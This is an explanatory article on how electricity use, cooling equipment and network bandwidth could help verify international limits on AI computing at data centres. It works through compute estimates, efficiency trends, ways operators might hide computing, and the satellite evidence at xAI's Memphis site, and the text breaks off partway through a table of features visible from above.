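# Power, cooling and network bandwidth as evidence in verifying limits on AI computing

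## What are power, cooling and network readings meant to check?

A data centre is a building or group of buildings that houses computers and the electrical, cooling and network equipment that keeps them running. Companies train and run the largest artificial intelligence (AI) systems in data centres. Several groups of researchers have proposed ways for states to limit this computing by agreement, much as they once agreed to limit missiles and nuclear tests. Each proposal needs a way for states to check whether the others are complying. Electricity use, heat and data traffic could serve as evidence because an observer can measure them without opening a server or reading any code.

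In arms control, verification means using practical measures to check whether a party is keeping an agreement. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) cites the standard of Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought verification was good enough if it could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator its benefit. Under that standard, a few forbidden servers in a basement may go unnoticed as long as a decisive build-up is detected.

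States want such checks because one that holds back alone may fall behind its rivals while doing little to reduce the dangers of AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, points to AI that lowers the barriers to weapons of mass destruction or escapes human control. Rivals have cooperated against dangers of that size before, and better checks can widen what they are willing to sign. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that new ways of verifying missiles helped make possible the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces. But verification does not create an interest in restraint where the parties have none, as *When the world's at stake*, a 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, points out.

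### Why an agreement would limit computing

An AI model is, roughly, a very large table of numbers and a program that calculates with them. Training builds or changes a model by using data to adjust those numbers. Inference runs a finished model to produce outputs, such as the answer to a user's question. Both use compute, the amount of calculation an AI system uses or has available. Engineers count compute in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. A rule limiting the calculation that goes into one model would set a number of FLOP, while a rule limiting the size of a data centre would set a number of FLOP/s. Since data centres hold chips of different makes and ages, analysts often convert their capacity into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (AI processors introduced in 2022) that would supply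 the same computing.

States could instead ban particular models or uses of them, but such a ban would be hard to verify because a trained model is a file, which its owner can copy to a second machine without changing the first. Mittelsteadt adds that AI software leaves no visible marker when it runs, and that states and companies guard their code too closely to let inspectors read all of it.

Harack and colleagues argue that compute is easier to put under verifiable controls than data or algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI, because it is physical. Nobody can develop or run a model without hardware. Specialised AI chips far outperform ordinary ones, so a state that tried to escape a limit by using general-purpose computers would be at a serious disadvantage.

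A limit on compute limits what AI can do only indirectly. Baker and colleagues concede that even perfect proof that a developer trained a model with fewer than a set number of operations would not show whether the rule deals with the danger. Harack and colleagues plan for two developments that would weaken such rules: algorithms that get more capability out of the same compute, and training spread over several smaller sites with little loss of efficiency. They present both as pessimistic assumptions meant to make the design robust, not as forecasts.

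### Declared and undeclared sites

An agreement to limit AI computing would probably oblige each party to report its large data centres. Those in the reports are called declared facilities, and any that a party keeps out are undeclared. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would have the parties gather their AI chips into declared facilities, where monitors could track how the chips are used or confirm that they are switched off. This arrangement is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities worldwide.

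At a declared facility, the inspector knows the address and can ask for a meter on the power supply, then compare the reading with what the operator has stated. A search for an undeclared facility has to cover a whole country without a meter. It depends largely on national technical means, the satellites and other tools that a state uses to observe another without its cooperation. The observer has to pick out one hidden data centre among all the other large users of electricity, and may miss it or raise a false alarm by flagging an innocent facility as a possible violation. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts the draw of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts (MW). An electricity company would certainly notice a load of that size, but cryptocurrency mines and ordinary data centres draw as much, so the size alone does not show what the electricity is used for.

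Sources differ, at least in emphasis, on how hard the search would be. According to the draft treaty's commentary, large AI data centres should pose little difficulty because intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls detecting undeclared or "dark compute" facilities a critical challenge for such agreements. The two views are compatible if the commentary is about today's sites, which nobody had a treaty-related reason to hide, and the paper is about sites that a state might build after signing.

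A party may also declare a building but not everything that goes on inside it, so Baker and colleagues divide verification by use as well as by site. For declared uses, the verifier must confirm that the operator produced its models and outputs as it claims, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. For undeclared uses, the verifier must account for all the computing at known data centres and establish that no party has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. A power meter could help account for computing at known sites, but it could not, on its own, show what properties a model has.

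### Capacity and activity

What a site could do and what it is doing are separate facts, and a treaty might limit either. The compute used over some period is a product of four quantities:

$$C = N \times R \times u \times t$$

Here $N$ is the number of chips, $R$ the peak speed of each in FLOP/s, $u$ the fraction of that peak which the work achieves, and $t$ the time in seconds. Capacity is $N \times R$, and activity is $N \times R \times u \times t$. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, 10,000 H100-equivalents running at about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s each could perform at most $7.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. They would perform $3.1 \times 10^{25}$ at 40 per cent of peak, and none if they stood idle. The building, its transformers and its cooling plant would be the same in all three cases.

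An outside observer cannot see capacity or activity directly and has to infer each from a proxy indicator, an observable quantity related to the hidden one. The size of a substation is a proxy for capacity, and the electricity flowing through it at a given hour is a proxy for activity. Every facility also uses electricity for cooling and other overheads, so the reading must be corrected to find the IT load, which is the electricity that the computers themselves use. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's total electricity use divided by its IT load, so a site that draws 13 MW at a PUE of 1.3 has an IT load of 10 MW.

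### Reinhold and Reuter's five measurements

The idea of judging a computing site by its utilities entered arms control through concern about the spread of military cyber units and software built for attack, rather than about AI. Thomas Reinhold and Christian Reuter, of the Technical University of Darmstadt, set it out in a textbook chapter, *Verification in Cyberspace* (2019), which they revised under the same title for a new edition in 2024.

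They began by asking which methods from older treaties would work for software. Those treaties restrict where weapons may be, how many a state may have, what measurable properties they may possess, and who may trade in them. Rules about location fail because nobody can sensibly tie the storage and processing of data to one place. Rules about number fail because data, unlike a tank, has no separate physical existence and anyone can duplicate it. An owner can also conceal it in a hidden volume, an encrypted area that looks like free space on a disk. Inspectors could count computers instead, but armies and businesses use the same machines, so the count would not separate what is permitted from what is forbidden. Trade controls have the same problem. A companion chapter, *Arms Control and Its Applicability to Cyberspace* (Reinhold and Reuter, 2024), adds that states have no agreed classification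 of cyber weapons, so a treaty would lack a definition of what it limits.

The remaining option was a threshold, which suits dual-use technology (technology with both civilian and military uses) because compliance then depends on how much the technology is used, not merely on whether it is present. A threshold requires a measurable quantity, so Reinhold and Reuter looked for quantities that an inspector could read "from the outside", without altering the hardware or software. They listed five, three of which pair a figure for the site's capacity with one for its current load.

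| Measurement | What the site could handle | What it is handling now |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Total power supply | Current consumption |
| Cooling | Available cooling and its thermal power | Current heat production |
| Network bandwidth | Available bandwidth | Current flow of data over monitored connections |
| Links to other networks | Number of links and their maximum transmission performance | – |
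| Maintenance staff | Number of people the systems require | – |

The list leaves out processor power and storage, though these are more direct evidence of what a verifier wants to know, because measuring them would require direct access to every machine. "Outside" measurements here can include those taken on the site, such as by a meter on the incoming power supply or a monitor where the site's network joins others. An operator would normally have to let someone install these devices, so the list suits declared facilities better than undeclared ones, although a satellite may detect some of the same features, such as cooling equipment on a roof.

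Reinhold and Reuter expected these quantities to be hard to disguise or manipulate because they are physical and visible, unlike a program, which can be stored in a hidden volume. They also expected the measurements to be cheap, since operators already log most of them for their own purposes and would mainly need to add tamper-proof storage for the logs. They tested neither expectation, though it is reasonable to expect large objects to be hard to disguise. Their chapter leaves aside the engineering of power and cooling measurements as well understood, and its conclusion lists preventing circumvention and manipulation as a subject for further research.

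Both editions of *Verification in Cyberspace* call the measurements "quite rough" and suited to estimating the overall size of a facility. The 2019 edition also rules them out for monitoring day-to-day use or real-time activity such as a secret cyber operation, in a sentence that the later edition drops. This is slightly at odds with the right-hand column of the table, since current consumption and data flow do change with use. *Verification in Cyberspace* nevertheless treats all five measurements as signs of size. To follow activity, it proposes a second, more intrusive set of observations: the metadata of network connections (who exchanged how much data with whom, and when), the use of services that conceal a connection's origin, and attempts to exploit known security holes.

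In their account, the rough measurements are mainly useful for showing change. A record kept over a long period can show that a site has grown or that a new one has appeared, whereas a single reading means little. Their example is a 2013 investigation by the security company Mandiant. Its analysts noticed that network bandwidth and related infrastructure had expanded in one area of China, and used this, along with other evidence, to support their conclusion that the Chinese army housed a cyber unit there.

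A steady power reading is harder to interpret than a rising one, because computing capacity can grow without drawing more power if the operator installs more efficient chips. In a footnote, Reinhold and Reuter imagine a 10-kilowatt limit on a facility's power supply and remark that the same 10 kilowatts would support markedly more computing after some years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that the performance per watt of AI chips grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, an operator who replaces the chips could do about ten times as much computing with the same power supply after five years ($1.6^5 \approx 10.5$).

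The footnote is in a conclusion where Reinhold and Reuter call for research into how thresholds could keep pace with the technology. They also leave open how effective monitoring any particular quantity would be, since some of the quantities they discuss are "mere generic values". They evidently did not think measuring power, heat and bandwidth had solved the problem.

### From military software to AI data centres

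Early proposals for verifying AI agreements had little to do with data centres. Mittelsteadt wrote about how an inspector might establish whether AI could control a given function, such as the use of force, in military machines such as drones. One of his tools, loosely related to the power meter, is a sensor that records the radiation a device gives off while its code runs. An unexpected pattern might indicate tampering. However, the sensor monitors only one machine and is not meant to measure the scale of computing.

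This work focuses on large-scale computing because of how developers now build the leading models. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) draws lessons from nuclear arms control for AI development that relies on thousands of specialised chips. Baker and colleagues later studied only "large-scale" use, which they define as thousands of AI chips running for several months.

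Rough measurements are therefore more useful for AI than for cyber weapons. Malware can do great harm from an ordinary computer, so a cyber unit's electricity use has little bearing on the harm it can do. A leading AI model needs a big site, and Reinhold and Reuter thought outside measurements could reveal a site's size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a figure of about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s, and at that rate the footnote's 10 kilowatts would run about eight. Two of the old objections are also weaker for AI, because inspectors can count the chips and locate the buildings that house them. The dual-use objection is as strong as before, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or serve a permitted one.

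*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes looking for undeclared sites by monitoring power grids and off-grid generation for loads that could belong to a large AI data centre. Harack and colleagues likewise expect states to learn roughly what other states are doing from their investments in chips and power infrastructure. But they think observing a state without its cooperation is of limited use for finding out which computations it is running, so they rely on cooperation for that.

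For declared sites, Baker and colleagues include power meters in what they call compute accounting. The operator first declares the computations that its chips have performed. Secure chips, which both sides have reason to trust, then check the declarations, for instance by repeating parts of the work to see whether the results match. Finally, the verifier adds up the declared computing and compares it with a total estimated from the meter readings, which need not identify individual computations. If the estimate is much higher than the declared total, some of the site's computing is unaccounted for.

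Baker and colleagues depart further from the Darmstadt list in their use of network measurements. Reinhold and Reuter meant external traffic, the data that crosses a data centre's boundary. Baker and colleagues propose devices that intercept internal traffic, the data that moves between machines inside, to look for discrepancies with what the operator has declared. This could reveal far more about the work, but it would require far more access. The 2019 list also used the number of staff as a sign of a facility's size, whereas Baker and colleagues want to interview staff and protect whistleblowers among them.

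Baker and colleagues expect that a determined opponent will be able to circumvent both the meters and the network devices until research makes substantial progress. The unsolved problems they list include a basic one, which is how to predict the power a given AI workload should draw on a given set of machines.

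## How much computing does an electricity supply reveal?

Estimating computing from a power reading takes two steps. The first is to work out how many chips the supply could run, and the second is to multiply that number by the chips' speed and the time they spend working. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) expect this to give a reasonable approximation of a facility's FLOP, provided the measurement of the energy reaching it is fairly accurate. They add that the estimate may catch only large violations. The smallest violation it can catch depends on the errors in each step.

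### From megawatts to operations

The number of chips that a supply can run is

$$N = \frac{P}{\mathrm{PUE} \times p}$$

where $P$ is the power reaching the facility and $p$ is the power per chip, including the chip's share of the server around it. Dividing by PUE leaves the IT load, and dividing that by $p$ gives the number of chips. Total compute then follows from the product introduced earlier, $C = N \times R \times u \times t$.

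For an H100, $p$ is well above the chip's rating of 700 watts, because the server also contains ordinary processors, storage and networking equipment. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods note from a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, multiplies the chip's rating by 1.82, a factor from Nvidia's specifications for its own H100 server. This gives about 1.27 kilowatts (kW) per chip.

A facility that draws 10 MW at a PUE of 1.25 has an IT load of 8 MW, enough for about 6,300 H100s. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the H100 up to $1.4 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP/s per watt at 16-bit precision, or about $9.8 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP/s for the whole chip. If the chips achieve 40 per cent of that peak, the site performs $2.5 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP/s and reaches $10^{25}$ FLOP in about 47 days. Wasil and colleagues put the training of the most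 powerful models of 2024 at roughly that amount, so a 10 MW site is large enough to matter for verification.

All of these inputs are uncertain, so the table varies them one at a time, with a 10 MW supply and H100 chips throughout.

| Change from the example | Chips | Days to reach $10^{25}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,300 | 47 |
| PUE of 1.09 | 7,200 | 41 |
| PUE of 1.44 | 5,500 | 54 |
| 14 per cent more power for IT equipment outside the servers | 5,500 | 54 |
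| 50 per cent of peak achieved | 6,300 | 38 |
| 30 per cent of peak achieved | 6,300 | 63 |
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | 6,300 | 23 |

The two PUE values come from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the documentation for its database of AI data centres. Google averaged 1.09 across its sites in 2025, while the Uptime Institute, an industry body, reports an average of 1.44 for data centres of 30 MW or more. The extra 14 per cent is Epoch AI's allowance for equipment such as the switches that connect servers. The 30 and 50 per cent are simply plausible values on either side of 40.

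Combining the unfavourable values for 16-bit work gives 82 days, and the favourable ones give 33. With 8-bit numbers, the favourable case falls to 16 days because an H100's peak speed doubles. That case is realistic, since Epoch AI believes that most leading training runs now use 8-bit numbers. The estimates therefore span a factor of five even when the observer knows the site's power and type of chip. The share of peak speed and the number format contribute more to this range than PUE does, and an electricity bill doesn't show either of them.

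An operator could hide some computing by overstating its PUE. In the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025), the proceedings of an American workshop, the computer scientist Adam Wierman calls the ratio fairly simple to measure and validate but open to manipulation. Suppose a 10 MW site has a true PUE of 1.1 but its operator declares 1.4. The declared ratio implies that the computers use 7.1 MW, when they actually use 9.1 MW. The difference would run about 1,500 undeclared H100s. A second meter on the IT load alone would expose this, if the operator let an inspector install one.

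### The same 10 megawatts with newer chips

A new site would probably no longer use H100s. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that in January 2026 the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, while the newer B300 brought in most of it. Epoch AI has published the power overheads for Nvidia's GB200 system, which puts 72 B200 chips, the B300's immediate predecessor, in a rack. The servers draw 1.53 times the power of the chips alone, and all the IT equipment draws 1.14 times the power of the servers.

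Nvidia rates each B200 chip at approximately 1.2 kW, with a 16-bit peak of approximately $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s. Including all the IT equipment, the power per chip is about 2.1 kW. At the same PUE of 1.25, 10 MW supports only 3,800 chips, but they reach $10^{25}$ FLOP in 30 days. H100s would take 54 days, with the same allowance for equipment outside the servers. An observer who mistook the B200 site for an H100 site would overestimate the number of chips and underestimate the computing.

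Cooling overheads are also shrinking. *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026), a chart from the Japanese banking group MUFG, shows cooling taking 30 to 35 per cent of a data centre's power, but forecasts that sites built for Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, will use more than 90 per cent for computing and other IT. That implies a PUE below about 1.11, so a 10 MW site would have more than 9 MW for its computers instead of the 8 MW in the example.

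These figures help explain why published rules of thumb disagree. *How to Catch a GPU* allows 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* allows the equivalent of 13 MW for 10,000 H100s. The formula gives 16 MW. The 13 MW rule matches the full power of the servers without cooling (12.7 MW). It is also consistent with an average over time, since Epoch AI finds that data centres typically draw 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity, and 80 per cent of 16 MW is about 13 MW.

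The 10 MW rule is too low for actual H100s at full load. An observer who applied it to a site full of H100s would expect a 10 MW supply to run 10,000 chips, when it can run only 6,300. But the rule counts H100-equivalents, which newer chips provide with less power. Epoch AI defines the unit by 8-bit speed, and by that measure the 3,800 B200 chips above amount to about 9,700 H100-equivalents. So the rule works well for a recent site with efficient cooling.

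The Decoder reports a still lower figure from Epoch AI, which estimates that the world's 15 million H100-equivalents need over 10 gigawatts (GW), or about 0.67 kW each. That is slightly less than the rating of a bare H100, so the total probably leaves out most of the servers and cooling. Anyone who writes a power figure into an agreement would have to specify whether it covers the chips, the servers or the whole site, and whether it means peak or average power.

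### Why a fixed power limit loosens

A limit in megawatts permits more computing as chips become more energy-efficient, a problem that Reinhold and Reuter's 10-kilowatt example illustrated early on. The latest measured rate of improvement for AI hardware is roughly 40 per cent a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use* (current to September 2026). At that rate, efficiency doubles about every two years and grows 5.4-fold in five.

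The five-year figure is about half of what the factor of 1.6 a year in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* implies. The difference matters for a treaty that lowers its power limit to offset gains in efficiency. If the parties assume that efficiency grows by 40 per cent a year, a 10 MW limit would have to fall to 7.1 MW after one year and 1.9 MW after five to hold computing constant. If efficiency in fact grew by 60 per cent a year, the 1.9 MW site would have almost twice the computing that the parties had intended.

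The amount of computing that a fixed power limit allows can grow over time. In January 2019, the AI supercomputer with the highest power capacity was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, with 13 MW according to Epoch AI. A 13 MW limit adopted that month would have permitted every AI supercomputer in existence at the time. Under the assumptions of the first example, the same limit would now permit a site with H100s that reaches $10^{25}$ FLOP in 36 days.

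Computing per watt can rise faster at an individual site than the average for chips, because the site's operator replaces old hardware in large steps. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, estimates that Google's data centre in Omaha has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power. It projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. Power would rise by two thirds while computing rose 4.5-fold. An observer who assumed that computing grew in proportion to power would expect about 330,000.

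Power limits would still restrain a developer trying to keep up with the leaders. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months, which is a factor of 2.5 a year. Efficiency improves by a factor of only 1.4 a year, so the remaining factor of 1.8 has to come mostly from more electricity. According to Epoch AI, the highest power capacity of any single data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. A state with a fixed supply could therefore increase its computing by about 40 per cent a year, while the leaders have managed 150 per cent. But those rates come from a period without limits, and a binding limit on power would give chip designers a stronger reason to improve efficiency.

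### What an operator could hide from a perfect meter

Everything so far assumes that the operator uses the chips normally. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, drop that assumption and ask how much undeclared work an operator could run even if the power meter made no errors. In their model, the operator controls the software, the numbers it multiplies, the clock speed and the idle states. The verifier trusts the meter and has already confirmed by some other method that the declared work ran.

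Power is $P = rF + P_0$, where $F$ is the number of operations per second, $r$ is the energy used per operation, and $P_0$ is the power used for everything else. The meter measures only $P$, and a few operations that each use a lot of energy can produce the same reading as many that each use little. The verifier therefore needs to know how widely $r$ can vary.

Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy used per operation on an A100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100, with 60 combinations of number format, memory location and input values. Multiplying zeros in 8-bit format used the least, 0.79 picojoules per operation (a picojoule is $10^{-12}$ joules). Multiplying 32-bit values chosen to switch as many transistors as possible used the most, 19.5 picojoules. Most of this 25-fold range came from the number format. Within 16-bit work, energy use still varied twofold, from 1.10 to 2.19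 picojoules, almost entirely because of the values being multiplied.

A cheating operator would perform the declared work as cheaply as possible. The verifier cannot rule out that honest work would have cost more, so the saving is available for hidden work. The most that the energy reading permits is

$$C_{\text{hidden}} = \frac{(r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}})\,C_{\text{declared}} + \Delta E_0}{r_{\text{hidden}}}$$

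Here $r_{\text{high}}$ and $r_{\text{low}}$ are the most and least energy that a declared operation can use, $r_{\text{hidden}}$ is the least that a hidden operation can use, and $\Delta E_0$ is the uncertainty in the energy used for everything else. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. More declared work increases the amount of energy that could go to hidden work undetected but leaves less time for it, and the operator can hide the most work when declared work takes up 42 per cent of the chip's capacity.

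In that worst case, if the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and the hidden work uses 8-bit numbers, the chip could do 1.16 times as many hidden operations as the most 16-bit operations it could do in the whole period. The ratio can exceed 1 because 8-bit operations run twice as fast. If the hidden work also uses 16-bit numbers, the ratio is 0.66.

These figures are upper bounds and are probably loose. They combine the values most favourable to the cheat, which a single real schedule might not be able to achieve together. The energy figure for hidden work also comes from multiplying zeros, which would not train a model. But Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that used the same energy as an honest run and hid at least 41% of the chip's capacity. This suggests that an operator could hide a great deal of computing while using a normal amount of electricity.

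The meter is much more useful in combination with other checks. If the verifier can, among other things, repeat the declared work under the same operating conditions and measure the energy it takes, the bound falls as low as 0.059, or about 6 per cent of capacity. In the compute accounting that Baker and colleagues propose, the comparison with meter readings could therefore be fairly tight if the verifier can rerun the work, but it is weak if the meter is the only evidence. Kimpson and colleagues did their calibration on single A100s, using the chip's built-in energy counter, and could not fix the clock speed. Someone would have to repeat the measurements with an external meter on a large installation before a treaty relied on the exact numbers.

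### Contracted, installed and drawn power

An observer without a meter on the site has to find $P$ in other records, and these describe different quantities. Contracted power is what a utility has agreed to supply, and appears in applications and agreements for a grid connection. Installed power is what the equipment on the site could carry or use. Drawn power is what flows at a given time. Contracts may be signed years before construction, and a finished site seldom draws all the power it could.

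The power a site draws is the only electricity figure that bears directly on its activity, and it is the hardest to obtain. According to the National Academies proceedings, companies publicly disclose very little about their electricity use. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a state could get grid data through espionage or install its own devices to measure activity on the grid. Capacity is a poor substitute because a site may draw much less than its capacity. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's database have a combined capacity of 19.6 GW, including 15.1 GW for IT. If they ran at 60 to 80 per cent of total capacity, they would draw 11.8 to 15.7 GW on average, and treating capacity as consumption would overstate it by 25 to 67 per cent.

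A site with a low power reading may still contain AI chips. The A100 that Kimpson and colleagues tested drew between 63 and 96 watts with no work running, about 16 to 24 per cent of the 400-watt rating in MUFG's chart. An operator can also switch the chips off, which would cut the reading to almost nothing without reducing the site's computing capacity.

Substations are the most visible evidence of installed power. A substation lowers the high voltage of a transmission line to one the site can use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes an American one, seen from above, as a flat grey lot with steel frames, box-shaped transformers and metal conductors. A switchyard looks similar but only reroutes power, and generally has no visible transformers. Operators may put substations indoors in hot countries such as the United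 Arab Emirates, and Epoch AI notes that those in China often have a building over them, with only the cables showing.

The transmission lines that feed a substation are harder to put under a roof. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that even public satellite images show the lines to aluminium smelters and desalination plants, whose power needs are comparable to those of AI data centres. Its commentary proposes that national authorities or international inspectors visit any facility with unusually high power consumption.

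Permits and filings give more detail about a site's power demand. Grid operators publish some connection requests, and Epoch AI has used the new loads that the grid operator MISO announced in 2024, many of which were large data centres. In the United States, data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their backup diesel generators, and the permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Data centre operators often install enough backup capacity to cover the site's peak load, so backup capacity is a useful proxy for that peak. But Epoch AI warns that it is sometimes much lower than the peak, increasingly so at the largest AI sites. Permits also describe plans, which change, and not every local government publishes its permits.

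Combining several sources gives a better estimate than relying on one. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's power capacity, some from direct reports and others from models of the cooling equipment and chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW. If a building were filled with B200 chips, that range would correspond to about 53,000 to 73,000 chips. Across its database, Epoch AI expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. In the 10 MW example, an error of that size would put the number of H100s anywhere from 4,500 to 8,800. This error adds to the uncertainty about what the chips are doing. It could also be larger under a treaty, because all of Epoch AI's evidence comes from operators who were not trying to mislead an inspector.

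### Substations and turbines in Memphis

Colossus, a supercomputer that Elon Musk's company xAI runs in Memphis, Tennessee, is a good test because the local utility published figures for its electricity supply. In July 2024, Memphis Light, Gas and Water marked two substations on a satellite image of the site: an existing one to the north-east with a capacity of 8 MW, and a planned one to the north-west with 150 MW.

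By October 2025 satellite images showed a third substation, to the south-east. It was about as large as the one in the north-west, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. The estimate agrees with what the utility said in May 2025, which was that xAI was receiving 150 MW and had requested another 150 MW, and that a new substation to supply it would be ready that autumn.

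The match is less impressive than it looks. The image showed that a third substation existed and how big it was, but the 150 MW figure came from the utility's label on a neighbouring substation. Without that label, an analyst would have needed to know how much power a substation of that size usually handles. The utility had also announced the extra 150 MW five months before the image was taken, so the estimate was not a blind prediction.

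The north-western substation had a capacity of 150 MW. The utility's statement gave 142 MW, which was the part of xAI's supply that came through that substation, and the other 8 MW came through the older one. The Federation itself calls the method only marginally accurate because of the gap between 142 and 150, but the two numbers measure different things. The capacities of all three substations add up to 308 MW, which is close to the contracted supply of 300 MW for a check from outside.

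The conversion also works reasonably well here. The Federation reports that the site has 200,000 AI chips. If each draws as much power as an H100 and its share of the server, and the PUE is 1.25, the site needs about 318 MW. That is 6 per cent more than the utility's total of 300 MW and 14 per cent more than the 280 MW power capacity Epoch AI gives for the machine. However, this calculation starts from a number of chips that the company had disclosed, and a verifier would usually have to estimate the number of chips from the power supply.

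For a time the grid figures also left out electricity that xAI generated on site with gas turbines. In 2024 xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines, but by April 2025 aerial photographs showed 35. The photographs came from a flight commissioned specifically to look for the turbines. The Federation regards the extra turbines as a clear violation of the permits. After public complaints, xAI began to dismantle them. In July 2025 it received approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

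The utility was delivering 150 MW that spring, enough to run about 94,000 H100s by the conversion above. Any electricity from the 35 turbines was additional. The photographs showed how many turbines were installed, but not how many were running or at what output, so the amount of electricity drawn remained unknown. They still revealed a breach of a numerical limit that the permit records would not have revealed, because the permits listed only what xAI was allowed to have.

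### Electricity generated on the site

The missing turbines are an instance of a general problem. A site's total consumption is

$$P = P_{\text{grid}} + P_{\text{on-site}} - P_{\text{exported}}$$

and the utility's records give, at best, the first and last terms. A site that generates half of its own electricity appears on the grid at half its real size. One with no connection does not appear there at all, however large it is.

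Operators have ordinary commercial reasons to generate their own power. A new grid connection can take longer than building the data centre, and Epoch AI describes operators generating power themselves so they can open sooner. At the National Academies workshop, Peter de Bock of the US Department of Energy said he expected some owners to find it cheaper to build and control their own small power plants. Ricardo Bianchini of Microsoft said at the same workshop that large cloud companies were already exploring microgrids, which are local networks that can generate power and share it with the main grid.

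It is hard to estimate what percentage of AI sites generate their own power in 2026, because a turbine on the site may be the main supply, a temporary one or a backup. Some of the largest sites, including Colossus and Stargate Abilene, have their own gas turbines. Epoch AI still expects almost every such data centre to connect to the grid at some point, and looks for a substation even where the first electricity comes from turbines. For most commercial sites, the gap in the grid records should therefore be partial or temporary.

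A state that wanted to hide a data centre would have no reason to connect it to the grid later. Wasil and colleagues list placing a data centre inside a power plant as a way to evade energy monitoring. The plant's transmission lines and substations would arouse no suspicion, and the data centre could draw electricity before it reached the grid. To detect this, an outside observer would have to notice that the plant was delivering less electricity than it should for the fuel it burned.

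On-site generation also leaves evidence. In the United States, gas turbines need an air-quality permit, whether they are the main supply or a backup. Their exhaust stacks and air intakes are visible from above. A large gas-fired site also needs a steady supply of fuel, which an inspector could meter instead of the electricity. Converting fuel use to power requires the turbine's efficiency, another figure that the operator knows better than the verifier.

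## What can cooling equipment and heat show from outside?

Electricity that a site generates for itself bypasses the utility's meter, but it still leaves the site as heat. A computer stores almost no energy, and its outgoing data signals carry negligible power, so nearly all the electricity that enters a server soon comes out as heat. A site with an IT load of 10 MW has to shed 10 MW of heat, plus the heat from its transformers, pumps and lights, for as long as the load lasts.

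### Carrying away 10 megawatts

The heat that a coolant carries away is

$$Q = \dot{m} \times c \times \Delta T$$

where $Q$ is the heat flow in watts, $\dot{m}$ is the mass of coolant passing each second, $c$ is its specific heat (the energy that warms one kilogram by one degree), and $\Delta T$ is the coolant's rise in temperature. Water has a specific heat of about 4,180 joules per kilogram per degree. If it warms by 10 degrees Celsius on its way through the building, removing 10 MW takes $10^7 / (4{,}180 \times 10)$, or about 240 kilograms of water per second.

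An inspector at a declared facility could run this calculation in reverse, with a flow meter on the pipe and a thermometer at each end. The thermometers would have to be accurate, because if each is wrong by half a degree, a 10-degree difference could be wrong by one degree and the calculated heat by 10 per cent. The inspector would also miss any heat that leaves by another route, as in servers where water cools the chips and fans cool everything else. Heat is only the site's power in another form, so it has the same weakness as power readings, where Kimpson and colleagues found that a chip can do very different amounts of calculation with the same energy.

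The warm water must then release its heat to the surroundings. In a cooling tower, fans draw air through the water and some of it evaporates. Evaporating a kilogram takes about 2.4 megajoules, so removing 10 MW entirely by evaporation uses about 4.2 kilograms of water per second, or 360 tonnes a day. Real towers also lose some heat by warming the air, so they evaporate less than this, but operators drain off some water to stop minerals building up and take more from the mains to replace it. A water bill could therefore be another proxy, but not at every site. SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research*, a bulletin from a company that sells monitoring data, quotes the developer of the Stargate site in Abilene as saying that its cooling water circulates in a closed loop and none is consumed.

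Sites like Abilene use fans to blow their heat into the air. Construction Dive reports that Arizona State University researchers measured the exhaust of air-cooled equipment at four data centres near Phoenix and found it 14 to 25 degrees Fahrenheit (8 to 14 degrees Celsius) warmer than the surrounding air. At those temperature differences, removing 10 MW of heat takes roughly 600 to 1,100 cubic metres of air per second. Moving that much air requires many fans with open sky above them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives this as a key reason outsiders can find large data centres.

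### Recognising the equipment from above

Ordinary satellite cameras record reflected sunlight. The Federation of American Scientists describes what an analyst should look for at sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, mostly in images with a resolution of 50 centimetres per pixel.

| Feature | Appearance from above | Resolution needed | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data hall | Large building with a flat, usually pale roof | 10 m for the outline, 50 cm for details | Warehouse |
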